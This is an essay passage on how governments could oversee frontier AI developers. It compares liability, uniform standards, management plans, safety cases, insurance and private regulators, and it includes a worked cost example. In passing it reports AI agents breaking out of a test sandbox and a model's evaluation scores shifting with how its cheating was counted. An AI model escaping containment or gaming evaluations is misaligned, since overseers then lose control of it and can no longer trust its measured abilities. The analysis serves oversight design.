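Governments can also combine regulation with liability. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, considered a regulator that cannot tell dangerous firms from safer ones and has to set one standard for all of them. Its best option is to require the precautions that would suit a firm of average risk. Safer firms then take too many precautions and more dangerous firms take too few. Firms that fear lawsuits adjust their precautions to their own risk, but they take too few if they might escape a suit or be unable to pay the damages.

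In an invented example, an accident at developer A would cause $49 million of harm and one at developer B would cause $289 million. An accident is certain without precautions, and spending *x* million dollars on them lowers the chance to 1/(1 + x). If *h* is the harm in millions, the ideal spending minimises

x + h/(1 + x)

which gives x = √h − 1. A developer that expects victims to sue successfully with probability *q* counts only *qh* of the harm, so it spends √(qh) − 1. The table shows the results in millions of dollars.

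| Arrangement | A spends | B spends | Total cost of precautions and expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal precautions | 6 | 16 | 46 |
| One standard for both | 12 | 12 | 50 |
| Lawsuits only, 25% chance of paying | 2.5 | 7.5 | 58 |
| Lawsuits only, 64% chance of paying | 4.6 | 12.6 | 47.2 |
| Lawsuits with a 64% chance, plus a minimum standard of 6 | 6 | 12.6 | 46.9 |

A regulator that could tell A from B would save $4 million compared with one that couldn't, so it should pay no more than that to find out. If lawsuits have a 64% chance of success and the regulator adds a low minimum standard, knowing which firm is which would save only about $0.9 million. The regulator therefore has to know less when lawsuits are likely to succeed. If the chance is only 25%, lawsuits add nothing to the uniform standard, and not knowing which firm is which costs the full $4 million. Lawsuits alone beat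 the uniform standard in this example only if their chance of success is above about 44%.

Shavell also considered a regulator that knows something none of the firms know, such as how dangerous a shared technology is. The regulator can then set a standard to correct for firms that underestimate the danger. This possibility is the strongest reason to pool AI reports.

In the model, the regulator knows how much each precaution reduces the risk. For frontier AI, even the developers don't know this, so learning their secrets would not fully solve the problem.

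### Six kinds of rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes rules by the stage at which they intervene in a company's work. A regulator can prescribe the technology a company uses, set a limit on the results, or require the company to plan how it will control its own risks. Three other approaches have supporters in AI policy: safety cases, liability backed by insurance, and government-licensed private regulators. The table applies all six to a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks.

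| Rule | What it might require | What the authority must know before | During | After an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed safeguards | Test the model only on an isolated network, and release it only with a specified filter | Which safeguards work on every developer's models | Whether they are in place and switched on | How the model got past them, and whether to change the rule |
| Performance threshold | With its safeguards on, the model completes at most 5 of 100 set hacking tasks | Which tasks predict real attacks, and what score is safe | The true score of each new version | Whether the test missed the ability or the limit was too high |
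| Management plan | Find the ways the model could attack others, choose controls, check them and correct failures | What a competent plan contains | Whether staff follow the plan | Whether the plan was bad or staff ignored it |
| Safety case | Show that the risk of a serious attack is below a stated level | How much risk is acceptable, and how to judge the evidence | Whether the assumptions still hold | Which claim was false |
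| Liability with insurance | Pay for the damage, and carry a minimum amount of cover | How large the losses could be | Whether the policy is valid and the insurer can pay | Who caused the attack, what it cost and, under some laws, whether the developer was careless |
| Licensed private regulator | Accept supervision by a private body that must keep attacks below a set level | What level to set, and which bodies are competent | Whether the bodies are lenient or miss problems | Whether the developer or its private regulator failed |

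A regulator needs the most detailed technical knowledge in advance when it prescribes specific safeguards. Coglianese and Lazer think this approach suits industries whose companies work in similar ways and whose technology is stable. Frontier developers may share many methods, but these change quickly. A rule requiring isolated networks might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox.

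A performance threshold lets the developer choose its own safeguards, but the regulator must be able to measure the result. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating, so a regulator could not have reliably told whether the model exceeded a legal limit of 100 hours.

Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for management plans when an authority can neither measure the results well nor prescribe one technology for everybody. In their example from food safety, American meat inspectors relied on sight and smell, which are poor ways of detecting microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to analyse their own hazards. A plant must find the points in its process where it can control a hazard, set a limit at each point and decide how often to check it. If a check fails, the plant has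 to correct the cause and keep the product off the market. Inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples.

An AI developer could treat the connection between a test and the internet as one of these control points. The limit might be zero connections to unapproved addresses, and software could check it before every run. An official could ask for the check's results without understanding the rest of the test. The check would probably have revealed the open connection in Irregular's tests if the plan had included it.

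Plans are of limited use if companies can ignore them. A Massachusetts law requires companies to plan how they will use fewer toxic chemicals, but it keeps the plans secret and does not require companies to carry them out. By contrast, California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they write.

A safety case requires more, because the developer has to show that its precautions are sufficient. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four parts: a safety objective, an argument that the system meets it, the evidence, and the conditions under which the argument holds. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be less than one in ten million a year. A regulator relying only on accident records would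 need about 30 million years of use without such an event to be 95% confident that the system met this limit. The developer would therefore have to argue indirectly, for example by showing that the model cannot perform a necessary step of an attack.

### Who judges the answer

Plans and safety cases let developers design their own precautions, but someone still has to judge whether those precautions are good enough. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that regulators are better at assessing what a company does than at writing detailed rules. They therefore recommend starting with broad principles, supervising companies closely, and adding specific rules as people learn more.

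The assumption is plausible, because finding a hole in an argument is often easier than designing a safe system. A reviewer who reads that a test has no internet access can ask how anyone verified it. But four developers accepted Irregular's tests without finding the open connection, and an official might have accepted them too. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that reviews are subjective, so a weak safety case may sometimes pass. They found little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work in other industries, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics say safety cases create false confidence because good ones are so hard to write and review.

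A regulator that relies on plans or safety cases therefore needs fewer facts than one that prescribes safeguards, and it may not need a complete picture of the industry. But it needs people with enough technical judgement to recognise a bad plan or safety case, probably at least a few dozen, and such people are scarce.

### Whether insurers can do the judging

An insurer has a financial reason to find out how risky a developer is. It can charge careless developers more, require particular safeguards or refuse to pay if a developer breaks the terms. But insurance can make a company less careful because someone else pays for its accidents. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect, and he cites cases in which insurers underpriced policies to win customers or even encouraged customers to hide information.

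So far insurers seem to know too little about AI to take on this role. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that American state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. It says the most basic problem is that insurers cannot see which models a customer runs or whether the customer has the controls it claims. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, or 1.5% of the $20 billion that Trout considered. CSIS wants the government to build a database of AI incidents because insurers need such data to set prices, so insurance would depend on incident reporting rather than replace it.

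Insurance also depends on liability. It is unlikely to make companies bear the costs of their accidents if they are not liable for them, according to comments published by the Institute for Law & AI on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that supplies other companies with an AI model, and finds that making the developer liable can raise or lower overall safety investment. Liability gives the developer a reason to want its customers to be careful, but the developer may pass the cost on through higher fees, which leaves them with less money for safety. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff draw on the history of cyber insurance and doubt that liability is the most effective route to safer AI.

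Trout's own proposal deals with part of the information problem. He would require developers to insure against catastrophes and encourage them to form a single specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. This insurer would see incidents at every member company, as a central regulator would, and each member would help pay for the others' accidents. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* instead suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a defined disaster happens, and says regulators could make them a condition of a licence. Officials would still have to decide how much cover is enough and what counts as a disaster.

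### Private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market for regulation in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the results it wants and license private bodies to achieve them. Developers would have to buy supervision from one of these bodies but could choose which. The bodies would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and could pay technical staff more than a ministry. CSIS recommends a narrower version in which governments license independent organisations to verify companies' controls, and California considered something similar in 2025.

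Under this arrangement, officials need to know less about each model, but they have to know enough about the private regulators to identify the lenient ones. A developer may choose the most lenient regulator, as polluting plants in Gujarat could choose their auditors. The same problem arose before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the credit-rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed.

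The government could inspect a sample of each private regulator's work and withdraw licences, but disasters are too rare to show quickly which private regulators are good. If a well-supervised developer has a 1% chance of a disaster each year and a badly supervised one has a 5% chance, the badly supervised one still has a 77% chance of having no disaster in five years. Officials would have to judge the private regulators' methods, and so do much of the work they had hoped to delegate. CSIS is also uncomfortable that private standard-setters need not answer to voters or consider anyone's losses but their own.

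### The costs of knowing too much

A regulator that knew everything would hold files more attractive to a thief than any one company's records, because those files might describe jailbreaks that nobody has fixed and the weak points in several companies' security. In January 2024, intruders broke into a system where CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, kept chemical plants' security assessments. CISA found no evidence that the intruders had taken any data, but it had to warn the plants.

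The simplest safeguard is to collect less information. Examiners can read the most sensitive documents at the developer's offices and take away only their conclusions, and model weights never need to leave the company. A related proposal appeared in an October 2023 open letter from more than 50 security specialists about the EU's planned Cyber Resilience Act, which would require manufacturers to report software flaws that attackers are exploiting. The specialists wanted companies to report a flaw only once a fix was available, so that the authorities would not accumulate a list of unfixed flaws. Delaying reports of AI incidents in the same way would have a drawback, because other developers may need the warning before a fix exists.

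Dependence on the regulated companies is harder to prevent. Officials who need developers' explanations, staff and goodwill may come to see risks as the developers do. Buhl and colleagues warn that reviewing safety cases may leave more room for favours than enforcing fixed rules, and that regulators may build less expertise of their own. But they note that companies may find it easier to lobby officials who are writing rules.

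Aviation has had this problem despite long experience with safety regulation. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, the Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. An international review found in 2019 that the agency had known too little about the new flight-control software to assess it independently. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators publish how they review safety cases, explain individual decisions and submit to audits. A waiting period before officials may join a developer would also help, although it could deter some of the few qualified people from working for the government.

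Governments may also want the information for other purposes. A report on how a model breaks into computers can help officials prevent such attacks or carry them out. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their software products to its industry ministry within 48 hours. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in *Sleight of Hand* (2023) that the ministry shares such reports with organisations linked to China's intelligence services. The specialists who criticised the European law wanted it to forbid agencies from using reported flaws for intelligence, surveillance or attacks.

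Lawmakers can repeal a legal ban on sharing data. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of American census answers, and a year later the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Only deleting the data protects completely against such changes, but old records can be valuable. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching them. As a compromise, developers could preserve their logs while the regulator keeps only short reports, with a right to request the logs when it can explain why it needs them.
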